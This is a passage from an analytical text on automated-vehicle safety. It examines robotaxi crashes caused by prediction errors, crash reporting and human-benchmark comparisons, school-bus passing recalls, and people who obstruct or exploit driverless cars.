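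The operator was meant to be the safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

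Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December. Its new software kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked at once. Uber simulated the crash with this software and reported that the car would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The result is encouraging, but engineers who know exactly how a crash happened can be expected to produce software that passes a test based on it.

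### Cruise, 2022: a car in the wrong lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco was turning left across oncoming traffic. A Toyota Prius was approaching at about 64 km/h in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 40 km/h. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the street that the Cruise car was entering. A safety function braked hard to avoid a head-on collision, and the car stopped in the junction. The Prius went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that people in both vehicles were treated for minor injuries.

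In a report to the California authorities, quoted in Fox Business' *NHTSA investigating Cruise autonomous taxi crash in San Francisco*, Cruise attributed the stop to "the oncoming Toyota Prius". Cruise later explained, in a recall report filed at NHTSA's suggestion, that its software had expected the Prius to turn.

Cruise argues that its car chose the less dangerous of two risks, and that the police found the other driver most at fault. Both may be true, but the Prius's speed was evidence that it would not turn right. A car that can corner at 4 m/s² has to slow to about 23 km/h on a curve with a radius of 10 metres. Braking hard from 64 km/h to that speed takes about 18 metres. Once the Prius was within that distance of the turn and had not slowed, it could no longer make the turn. Cruise doesn't say how far the Prius was from the turn when its own car braked, so an outsider can't tell whether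 the prediction was reasonable at that moment.

The company also points out that this was its only such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. With only one crash, the true rate could still be as high as one in 22,000 turns. A count of the turns that involved a speeding car in a right-turn lane would be more useful, but Cruise doesn't give that either.

The software repair on 6 July improved prediction, and Cruise determined that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

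### Cruise, 2023: the hidden half of a bus

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible middle, pulled out from a stop in San Francisco ahead of a driverless Cruise car. The car initially detected both sections, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and ran into the back of the bus.

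Keeping track of hidden objects is normally good practice, since a cyclist who disappears behind a van is still there. In this crash, the software relied on its estimate of a section it could no longer see, even though the section in plain view was slowing. A simple monitor that used only the measured distance and speed of the nearest surface, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does, would probably have made the car brake earlier.

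Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January. All 300 vehicles with the affected software could have made the same mistake, but 70 days passed before one of them encountered a bus whose rear section blocked the view of its front section and which then braked.

### Waymo, 2023: the same pickup twice

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a turn lane, towing a pickup backwards. The pickup was angled partly into the lane to its right, where a Waymo vehicle came up behind it and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo vehicle was carrying riders, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes both collisions as low-severity.

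Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, which led the software to mispredict the pickup's movement. The company doesn't state where the software expected the pickup to go, but vehicles nearly always move in line with their wheels, and a predictor learns to expect this. If a pickup points 20 degrees away from its direction of travel and moves at 10 m/s, a prediction based on its heading is off by 3.4 metres after one second, about the width of a lane.

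Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, which is plausible. The second crash involved the same pickup, so it adds little evidence about how often they occur, but it does show that the software was likely to fail in any such encounter. Every vehicle in the fleet had the same predictor, whereas two human drivers might have judged the pickup differently. The first collision did not prevent the second, so an investigator should ask how quickly the company can warn the rest of its fleet about a hazard that one vehicle has just hit.

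### Zoox, 2025: a car that stopped

In the side-road example, the danger was that the waiting car would pull out. An empty Zoox robotaxi crashed in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 because it predicted that a car would pull out, but the car stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction". The company found that this error could occur only above 40 mph (64 km/h).

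James (2025), in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*, quotes the company's fuller account. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the car. The car instead stopped at the edge of the road to let the robotaxi through. The robotaxi braked hard but could no longer avoid the car.

Slowing down in its own lane would have been reasonable whether the car came out or stopped, while steering right helped only if the car came out. The higher speed left less room to correct the mistake. With a half-second delay and hard braking, a vehicle needs 29 metres to stop from 64 km/h, compared with 19 metres from 50 km/h.

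Zoox's two accounts differ on how fast the other car was moving. In the recall report, it "incrementally encroaches" from a driveway, but in the company's public statement it was "quickly approaching" the lane. If the car was creeping, the software had little reason to be confident that it would pull out, whereas a fast approach would make the prediction much easier to excuse. The recorded speed would settle this, but Zoox did not include it in either account.

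The company published a useful chronology. On 10 April, it used simulation to confirm the speed threshold and resumed driverless service where speed limits were below it. It found the root cause the next day, tested an update in simulation and on vehicles with safety drivers, and installed it on 16 and 17 April.

### Comparable crashes in 2026

The closest case of 2026 involves Avride, whose robotaxis carry passengers for Uber in Dallas. On 6 May, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury (*ODI Resume*, 2026). After an initial review of the videos, NHTSA described possible "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". In some of the crashes, Avride vehicles had changed lanes directly into other vehicles. Each Avride vehicle had an operator in the driver's seat when it crashed.

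Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers 223 vehicles. In wording that resembles Zoox's, the company writes that its software could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". It adds that operators had little time to intervene. Between January and March, Avride released three updates that restricted lane changes, and it finished installing them on 27 April. It filed the recall on 19 August, after NHTSA asked for details of the incidents.

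Avride's recall report describes a problem with changing lanes, but in the videos NHTSA also saw vehicles fail to slow for stopped traffic and hit stationary objects. The Next Web reports that the one injury occurred when a vehicle clipped the open door of a parked pickup.

The Waymo crash that injured a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is harder to classify. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings but no cause yet. A nine-year-old got out of the last of five cars queuing near a school and ran between two of them across the road. The Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and, according to the company, had braked to under 6 mph when it hit her (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

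The software may have had nothing to misjudge until the child appeared, so the issue is what it should have assumed about people hidden between cars at a school. NHTSA was aware of other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Speed also mattered, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes slightly more distance than stopping from 15, so if Waymo's figure is right, a vehicle doing 15 mph that reacted and braked in the same way would have stopped just short of her. A 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres before the point of impact.

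Other 2026 recalls concern vehicles that misread the road rather than another road user, so they don't belong with these crashes. They include the recalls over flooded roads and roadworks, and the one described in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, issued after a vehicle drove into a smoke-covered fire scene.

### Sorting the causes

"Prediction error" covers several faults that need different repairs.

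| Cause | What goes wrong | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | The software misidentifies the road user and expects the wrong behaviour | Uber |
| Wrong motion model | It detects the vehicle but misunderstands how it moves | Cruise 2023, Waymo |
| Too much confidence | It makes a plausible prediction and leaves no room for the alternative | Cruise 2022, Zoox |
| Expected courtesy | It counts on someone to make room | Google |
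| The other party reacts to the vehicle | The vehicle's own movement changes what the other person does | Possibly Zoox |

Better recognition would reduce misclassifications, but Uber's fix was sounder because it made predictions depend less on how the software classified a road user. Recognition will always fail sometimes, and a person's previous positions help predict their movement whatever category the software assigns.

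With a wrong motion model, the software can assign high confidence to predictions that are consistently wrong, so its own uncertainty estimates may not help. Comparing its predictions with what happens next would help. The rear of the articulated bus was slowing while the software predicted it would keep moving, and the pickup repeatedly failed to go where a vehicle with that heading should go. An automated vehicle could slow down when its predictions fail repeatedly in this way.

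Excessive confidence is partly a calibration failure, but a planner that acts only on the most likely future also contributes to it. The Cruise car seems to have planned this way when it stopped in the path of the Prius.

The last cause is the hardest to establish. The driver in Las Vegas may have stopped because the robotaxi was coming, because it had begun to swerve, or for some unrelated reason. The robotaxi's recordings show when the driver stopped, but not why. An investigator would have to interview the driver, and could recreate the scene in a driving simulator to see how often people stop when the robotaxi swerves and when it doesn't. Similarly, the Prius driver may have meant to go straight all along or may have swerved around a car that had stopped unexpectedly.

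The software behind Avride's lane changes may be overconfident, or it may rely on other drivers to make room. The company's description fits the first explanation, while NHTSA's word "assertiveness" suggests the second. The repair depends on which is right, because measuring gaps more accurately won't stop a vehicle from cutting in if its software relies on others to make room.

### Which earlier test could have caught each fault

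| Crash | Test |
|---|---|
| Google | Simulated merges in which the bus keeps its speed |
| Uber | Recordings of people crossing away from crosswalks, with a check that predictions stay steady when the category changes |
| Cruise 2022 | Simulated left turns in which a car in the turning lane goes straight on |
| Cruise 2023 | Articulated buses that hide their own front section and then brake, repeated before every release |
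| Waymo | Vehicles whose heading and direction of travel differ |
| Zoox | Cars that creep out of driveways and stop, at every speed the robotaxi may drive |

Most of these tests take few resources to run. The Uber test doesn't need a simulator in which other road users react to the vehicle, because the fault would show up in open-loop predictions. Replayed traffic wouldn't be enough for the Google, Zoox and Cruise left-turn crashes, because their outcomes depended on how the vehicle acted on its prediction.

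But this table is easy to write after the crashes, because engineers no longer have to pick out the towed pickup from a very long list of possibilities. For example, 200 unusual kinds of vehicle, 20 manoeuvres and 10 ways of hiding part of the view would make 40,000 combinations, before varying any speeds. Random testing wouldn't have helped much either. If the Cruise left-turn crash happened once in 123,560 turns, 1,000 simulated turns drawn from ordinary traffic would have had less than a 1% chance of including it.

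Waymo has the best excuse for not anticipating the situation its vehicles misjudged, because few people would have thought of a pickup towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. Cruise has a weaker excuse for misjudging the bus, because articulated buses are common in San Francisco and the company had just changed how its software handled them. Cars that edge out of driveways and stop are even more common, so Zoox should have had plenty of examples to test against.

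Uber had almost no excuse for software that made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told NTSB that they routinely met people doing this. The company had even trained its operators for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies, but nobody had turned this knowledge into a requirement for the predictor.

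An investigator can guard against hindsight by asking what the company knew at the time. Its list of tests, reports from operators and records of near-misses all have dates that help to establish this. Skipping a scenario that was on the list is a different failure from never having thought of it.

Hindsight can also make a repair look better than it is. Rerunning the crash with new software shows only that this crash would not recur, and a repair can easily introduce the opposite mistake. Suppose that of every 1,000 cars that creep out of a driveway, 900 stop and 100 keep going. If engineers make the software predict that every car will stop, they prevent the error behind the Las Vegas crash but leave the vehicle unprepared for the 100 that keep going.

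Zoox vehicles have also been too cautious. Zoox told NHTSA that in April 2024 one of its test vehicles wrongly anticipated a collision and braked too hard, and a motorcycle ran into it from behind. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) covers the recall that followed two such incidents and came less than a month before the Las Vegas crash. After any repair of this kind, the investigator should therefore ask how often the new software brakes or swerves for a car that stays put and how often it fails to respond to one that pulls out.

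## Monitoring the fleet after approval

Fleet monitoring looks for patterns across millions of miles, including dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet, whereas a crash investigation begins with an event that somebody has noticed. Manufacturers need this monitoring because the evidence behind an approval goes out of date when the fleet enters a new city, the software changes or people adapt to driverless cars. In Atlanta, where schools had recorded nine cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses, the district urged its bus drivers to use extra caution (Education Week, 2026).

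### What companies have to report

In the United States, the main source of crash data on automated vehicles is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which dates from 2021. The current version, from 2025, covers crashes on public roads in which an ADS was engaged at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out what companies must report:

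| Deadline | Crashes involving an ADS |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company hears of it | Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist |
| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the ADS vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |

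A company must report an alleged crash even if it hasn't verified it. The order also covers crashes that a vehicle allegedly contributed to without making contact, for example by braking. NHTSA expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year.

The $1,000 threshold is meant to filter out many minor crashes in which another driver hits a stationary ADS vehicle. NHTSA has found that reports of these crashes seldom help it find defects, but they could show validators that other drivers keep misjudging where the vehicle will stop.

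NHTSA has also declined to require reports of near-misses or mileage. It describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way of comparing companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for an agency that looks for defects, but the public can calculate crash rates only for companies that volunteer their mileage. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objects that companies may also keep the software version, the operational design domain (ODD) status and the description of the crash confidential. Without the software version, an outsider can't tell whether a crash happened before or after a repair. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could reconsider these choices then.

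The UN rules adopted in June 2026 make monitoring part of the approval system. Manufacturers will have to report "critical and significant occurrences" and fit vehicles with equipment that records safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which describes the draft. Depending on how authorities apply the term, "occurrences" could include events without a collision, which would make these reports more useful than the American ones for studying how people and vehicles interact. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the UN working group already lists in-service monitoring among the parts that need amending or improving.

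### The newest comparison with human drivers

The largest recent comparison is Waymo's own, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
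| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own vehicles drive most. It also raises the benchmark figure for crashes causing any injury, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Both sides of the comparison include crashes regardless of fault.

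The serious-injury result is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. For injuries of any kind, Waymo had about 183 crashes instead of the expected 1,024, so the range due to chance alone is only 79% to 85%. The assumptions matter more here, because without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%.

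Results also differ by city. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles. Most of that difference comes from the human drivers, whose rate on the streets Waymo uses is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.86. A fleet's average improvement over the benchmark could therefore fall when it expands into a city where people already drive safely, even if its own driving gets no worse.

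Waymo is assessing its own product, but an independent study from July 2026 helps to address that concern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, read descriptions of 736 crashes involving various companies and judged only 22% serious enough for people to report to the police, according to Carrier Management (2026). That 22% included 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates of such crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

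IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance in which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The study still depends on Waymo's mileage data and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) adds that IIHS considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large expansion of driverless vehicles.

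Critics also point out that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare (Quartz, 2026). Waymo addresses the first point by matching the benchmark to the same types of road and parts of each city, though it accepts that no comparison is perfect. This is a good answer for the streets it already uses, but it doesn't show how the vehicles would do elsewhere. The second point holds for deaths. At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce only about three fatal crashes, too few to compare reliably.

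Empty vehicles also complicate comparisons of injury rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed federal reports from all ADS operators and found that 52% of driverless vehicles had nobody inside when they crashed. Jang estimates that the absence of occupants to injure explains about 42% of the gap in how often crashes cause injury. It can't explain all of Waymo's result, because airbag deployments also fell by 82%, and they should depend much less on whether anyone is in the vehicle.

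### What a good average hides

The types of crash tell us more about how the vehicles deal with other people. For crashes with any injury, Waymo's figures include:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
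| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

The low number of injury crashes at junctions is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles usually respond well enough to avoid injuries when other drivers turn or pull out. Rear-end crashes have fallen much less and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, whereas they would make up a sixth at the human rate.

In the IIHS study, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's vehicles 40% less often per mile than they ran into the back of human-driven ones, and Waymo's vehicles ran into the back of others 91% less often than human drivers did. So even if Waymo's vehicles sometimes brake in ways that surprise the driver behind, they don't seem to be hit from behind more often than human drivers are. Because the crashes they cause fell further than the crashes other drivers cause, the latter make up a larger share of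 the rear-end crashes that remain.

Jang also found that in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, ADS vehicles were stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. This pattern is harder to interpret, because the ADS vehicle may have stopped sensibly to reduce the harm, or it may have frozen where other drivers didn't expect it. The crash descriptions may not show which happened, because operators write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the ADS vehicle had struck the other party, but a language model that read the descriptions identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven.

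The average also combines many versions of the software, so a serious fault in one release may hardly change it. It leaves out illegal manoeuvres that end safely and cases where people avoided a crash by braking hard for the vehicle. Waymo also excludes crashes in which its vehicle causes two other cars to collide but touches neither, because police data would not count the untouched vehicle. This exclusion makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out some of the harm a vehicle can cause through how others react to it.

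### How Waymo's vehicles came to pass school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the children are clear. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo vehicle in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the vehicle crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, then continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it likely that there had been similar incidents.

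Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The ADS had a feature meant to keep it from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The fault developed in four steps:

1. The vehicle stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other road users intended to do.
3. From this, it concluded that the vehicle might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
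4. The vehicle drove on to get out of the way, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The ADS already had a rule that overrode its duty to wait when it was holding up another vehicle. The problem began with a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. A school bus with its stop arm out is not trying to move, so a waiting car can't be holding it up. The new predictor may well have been better on average, but its errors now activated the rule when cars should have kept waiting for the bus.

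The approval rules against disrupting traffic can add to this risk, because they give manufacturers good reason to add features that get a stopped vehicle moving again. Each of these features may conflict with a rule that requires the vehicle to stay stopped. Waymo's fix prevented the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

It is generally safer to treat the duty to wait as a fixed limit and let the vehicle consider other people's convenience only when choosing between actions that respect that limit. Someone still has to decide what the vehicle should do if an ambulance comes up behind it while it waits, so engineers should test rules in pairs as well as individually. Thirty rules make 435 pairs, which is manageable in simulation. Engineers could have found this fault just by replaying recorded school-bus stops, because the error shows as soon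 as the vehicle starts to move.

### The incidents after the repair

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed new software between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and stated that no collisions had occurred. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its vehicles now did better than human drivers around school buses.

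The Austin school district had already told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The installation took 12 days, so some of those vehicles may still have had the old version, but that can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026. A Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms without a crash.

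This incident had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall report. The repair may have worked as Waymo intended, but the vehicle still passed the bus, which the repair was supposed to prevent. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo vehicle. Their behaviour supports Waymo's claim that people often drive badly in this situation, but regulators compare an ADS with a competent and careful driver, who would have waited.

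On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. The agency has not found that the repair failed and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its vehicles behave around school buses and had received no citations since March.

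Neither statement shows whether the repair worked. Citations miss some violations, and the first event that Waymo later linked to the fault didn't lead to one. Schools also close in the summer. NHTSA's statement lacks a denominator, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. Suppose the figures were:

| | Stopped buses encountered | Passed illegally | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
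| Before the repair | 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 |
| After the repair | 40,000 | 24 | 1 in 1,667 |

The repair would have cut the rate of incidents by 70%, even though most of the incidents would have come after it. But the vehicles would still be passing buses while children got on and off.

### How to show that a repair worked

NHTSA had asked for much of the necessary evidence almost a year earlier. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version it was running in each incident, and when it had asked for remote help. It also asked for video showing the vehicle's planned path and its predictions for other road users. A manufacturer could prepare this evidence for any repair in five steps:

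1. Define the failure by what the vehicle does, such as passing an extended stop arm, and not by the fault that engineers believe caused it.
2. Rerun recorded encounters with the old and new software, including cases where the vehicle ought to move, so that the repair doesn't leave it stuck.
3. After release, count every encounter as well as every failure, and record the software version each time.
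4. Check the company's count against an independent one. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded violations.
5. Sort the remaining failures by cause, including mistakes by remote staff.

The manufacturer should set a target before it looks at the results. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. It should also compare the new rate with the rate before the faulty release. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of illegal passing, which suggests the vehicles sometimes passed buses illegally before August too. If so, undoing the August change might only restore the earlier rate.

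Until a manufacturer has evidence that a repair works, it can limit the danger by changing where and when its vehicles operate. Austin's schools asked Waymo to keep its vehicles off the roads while children were being picked up and dropped off, and Waymo refused. It could at least have kept driverless vehicles away from streets with bus stops at those times, and tested the repair there with safety drivers on board.

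## People who obstruct or exploit driverless cars

Road users often act strategically towards each other. A driver who wants to merge may avoid looking at the car alongside, so that its driver has to make room. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which drivers kept up their speed to show pedestrians that they wouldn't give way, and in which pedestrians got more drivers to stop by staring at them. None of these people wants a crash. Driverless cars may encourage more of this behaviour, because people can learn how the cars respond.

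### Stepping out in front of a car that always stops

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the car both do better by going first, but if both go, both lose. A blog post, *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), illustrates the argument with payoffs of its own:

| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
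|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 3, car 1 | Pedestrian −5, car −3 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 0, car 0 | Pedestrian 1, car 3 |

As in the merging game described earlier, either side may end up going first. If the pedestrian thinks the car will stop with probability q, stepping out is worth 8q − 5 on average and waiting is worth 1 − q, so stepping out is better if q exceeds two thirds. With a more realistic payoff of −1,000 for being hit, q has to exceed 99.7%.

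Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians can step in front of a self-driving car whenever they like because they can be sure it will stop. Few can be that sure of a human driver, who may be drunk or looking at a phone. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagines city centres where pedestrians cross at will and cars barely move, and suggests that planners might respond by fencing off pavements or by giving the streets over to pedestrians.

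Millard-Ball acknowledges that the argument holds only if the car has room to brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h will still hit someone who steps out 15 metres ahead. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars are driverless, according to The Drive's account of his paper. That is easy with today's robotaxis, which carry conspicuous sensors, but may become harder.

Driverless cars don't always stop for pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler stepped onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and waited to see whether approaching Waymo vehicles would stop. In more than 20 attempts, about three in ten did, according to his account on Slashdot. The others might have braked if he had kept walking, but a pedestrian who has watched most of them drive past has little reason to be 99.7% sure that the next one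 will stop.

### What people do around driverless cars

Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat and filmed 67 people meeting the apparently empty car at Stanford University. Of the 30 they interviewed, 26 believed it was driving itself. People crossed normally, and only two walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it. This is weak evidence that people don't exploit driverless cars, because pedestrians already had priority at the crossing.

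In 2018, driverless pods carried passengers at about 15 km/h through a space shared with pedestrians and cyclists in Greenwich, London. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, reports on 66 people who crossed a pod's path and 264 who met or passed one. Of those who crossed, 89% didn't wait for the pod, compared with 60–65% in earlier studies of human-driven vehicles. But 95% of people moved aside when a pod approached head-on, and 73% did when it came from behind. Two men held up a pod; one deliberately stayed in front of it, and the other pressed his face to its window.

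Hulse concludes that the results did not support Millard-Ball's prediction. The passing results are better evidence for this conclusion than the crossing results. The 89% figure could mean that people were bolder around the pods, or only that the pods were slow. The study would have needed to include human-driven vehicles on the same path at the same speed to distinguish between these explanations.

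By contrast, *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* found no evidence that pedestrians or cyclists would stop or change course to give automated shuttles priority, according to Hulse. The study analysed 22 hours of video of the shuttles in France and Greece.

People may also become bolder with experience. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (2025), Chang, Yi and colleagues had 33 people in China spend 20 minutes on a road used by robotaxis, crossing it as often as they safely could. Their trust in the cars rose. Those who admitted to more careless habits as pedestrians tended to trust the cars more, perhaps because the cars had responded safely to their mistakes. Millard-Ball's argument depends on this kind of learning, but the study measured trust, not whether people began to take more risks.

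The largest study concerns drivers. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared cut-ins in Waymo's recordings:

| | Ahead of a Waymo vehicle | Ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68% | 52% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9% | 14% |

The difference in the median remained when the researchers compared vehicles travelling at similar speeds. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo vehicle's caution, or they may have more room to move in because it keeps a longer distance from the car ahead. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. The shorter gaps are less dangerous than they look, because the car cutting in was typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo vehicle, so the gap was widening.

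They recommend that automated vehicles keep an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, but a longer gap might attract more cut-ins. Their other recommendation, to calibrate simulated drivers on how people behave around automated vehicles, seems more useful, because a simulator based only on encounters between human drivers would include too few cut-ins at 5 to 10 metres.

### Deliberate interference

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel encouraged people in San Francisco to place traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis. Fortune (2023) reports that the group was protesting before a hearing on whether Waymo and Cruise could run their services around the clock. California's regulator approved the expansion that August. The cone obstructed the car's sensors, and the car stayed still until someone removed the cone. Engineers can't do much about this, because a vehicle with obstructed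 sensors ought to stop.

Since Waymo began service in Denver in September 2026, a man there has repeatedly pulled his Toyota in front of its vehicles, put traffic cones around them and thrown eggs at them. Stumpf reports about 30 incidents in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the vehicles treat the cones as marking an area they must not enter. The man's motive is unclear, although his car is registered to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor.

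Waymo says it works with the police when such incidents occur, and it put the cost at about $2,000. Making the vehicles ignore cones would be unwise, given the recall over closed roadworks. A remote assistant could look at the scene and direct the vehicle out if there is a clear path, but assistants also make mistakes, as happened in the school-bus incident in Austin.

People have also jammed a street without touching a vehicle. In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz got 50 people to order Waymo rides at once on a dead-end street in San Francisco. SFist (2025) calls it a prank in which nobody took the ride and each person paid a $5 no-show charge. The vehicles piled up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). Bedigan (2025) reports that the shutdown covered the immediate area.

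The group stopped a local service for $250 in charges, even though each vehicle went where a customer asked. Testing vehicles one at a time would not reveal this problem. The operator also has to test its dispatch system, for example by simulating a burst of bookings on one street and checking that the software limits how many vehicles it sends.

During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo vehicles on fire, and the company suspended service in the affected area. The protests weren't about driverless cars, so the vehicles may have been convenient targets. A vehicle surrounded by a crowd can't leave without pushing through people, so the operator's best option is probably to keep vehicles away.

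*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger left helpless in a Waymo vehicle during an act of vandalism. An automated driving system normally reduces risk by stopping, but this can leave passengers in danger if someone outside is attacking the vehicle. A safety case should therefore cover how passengers can get help and when the vehicle may edge away from an attacker.

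### Movements chosen to mislead a predictor

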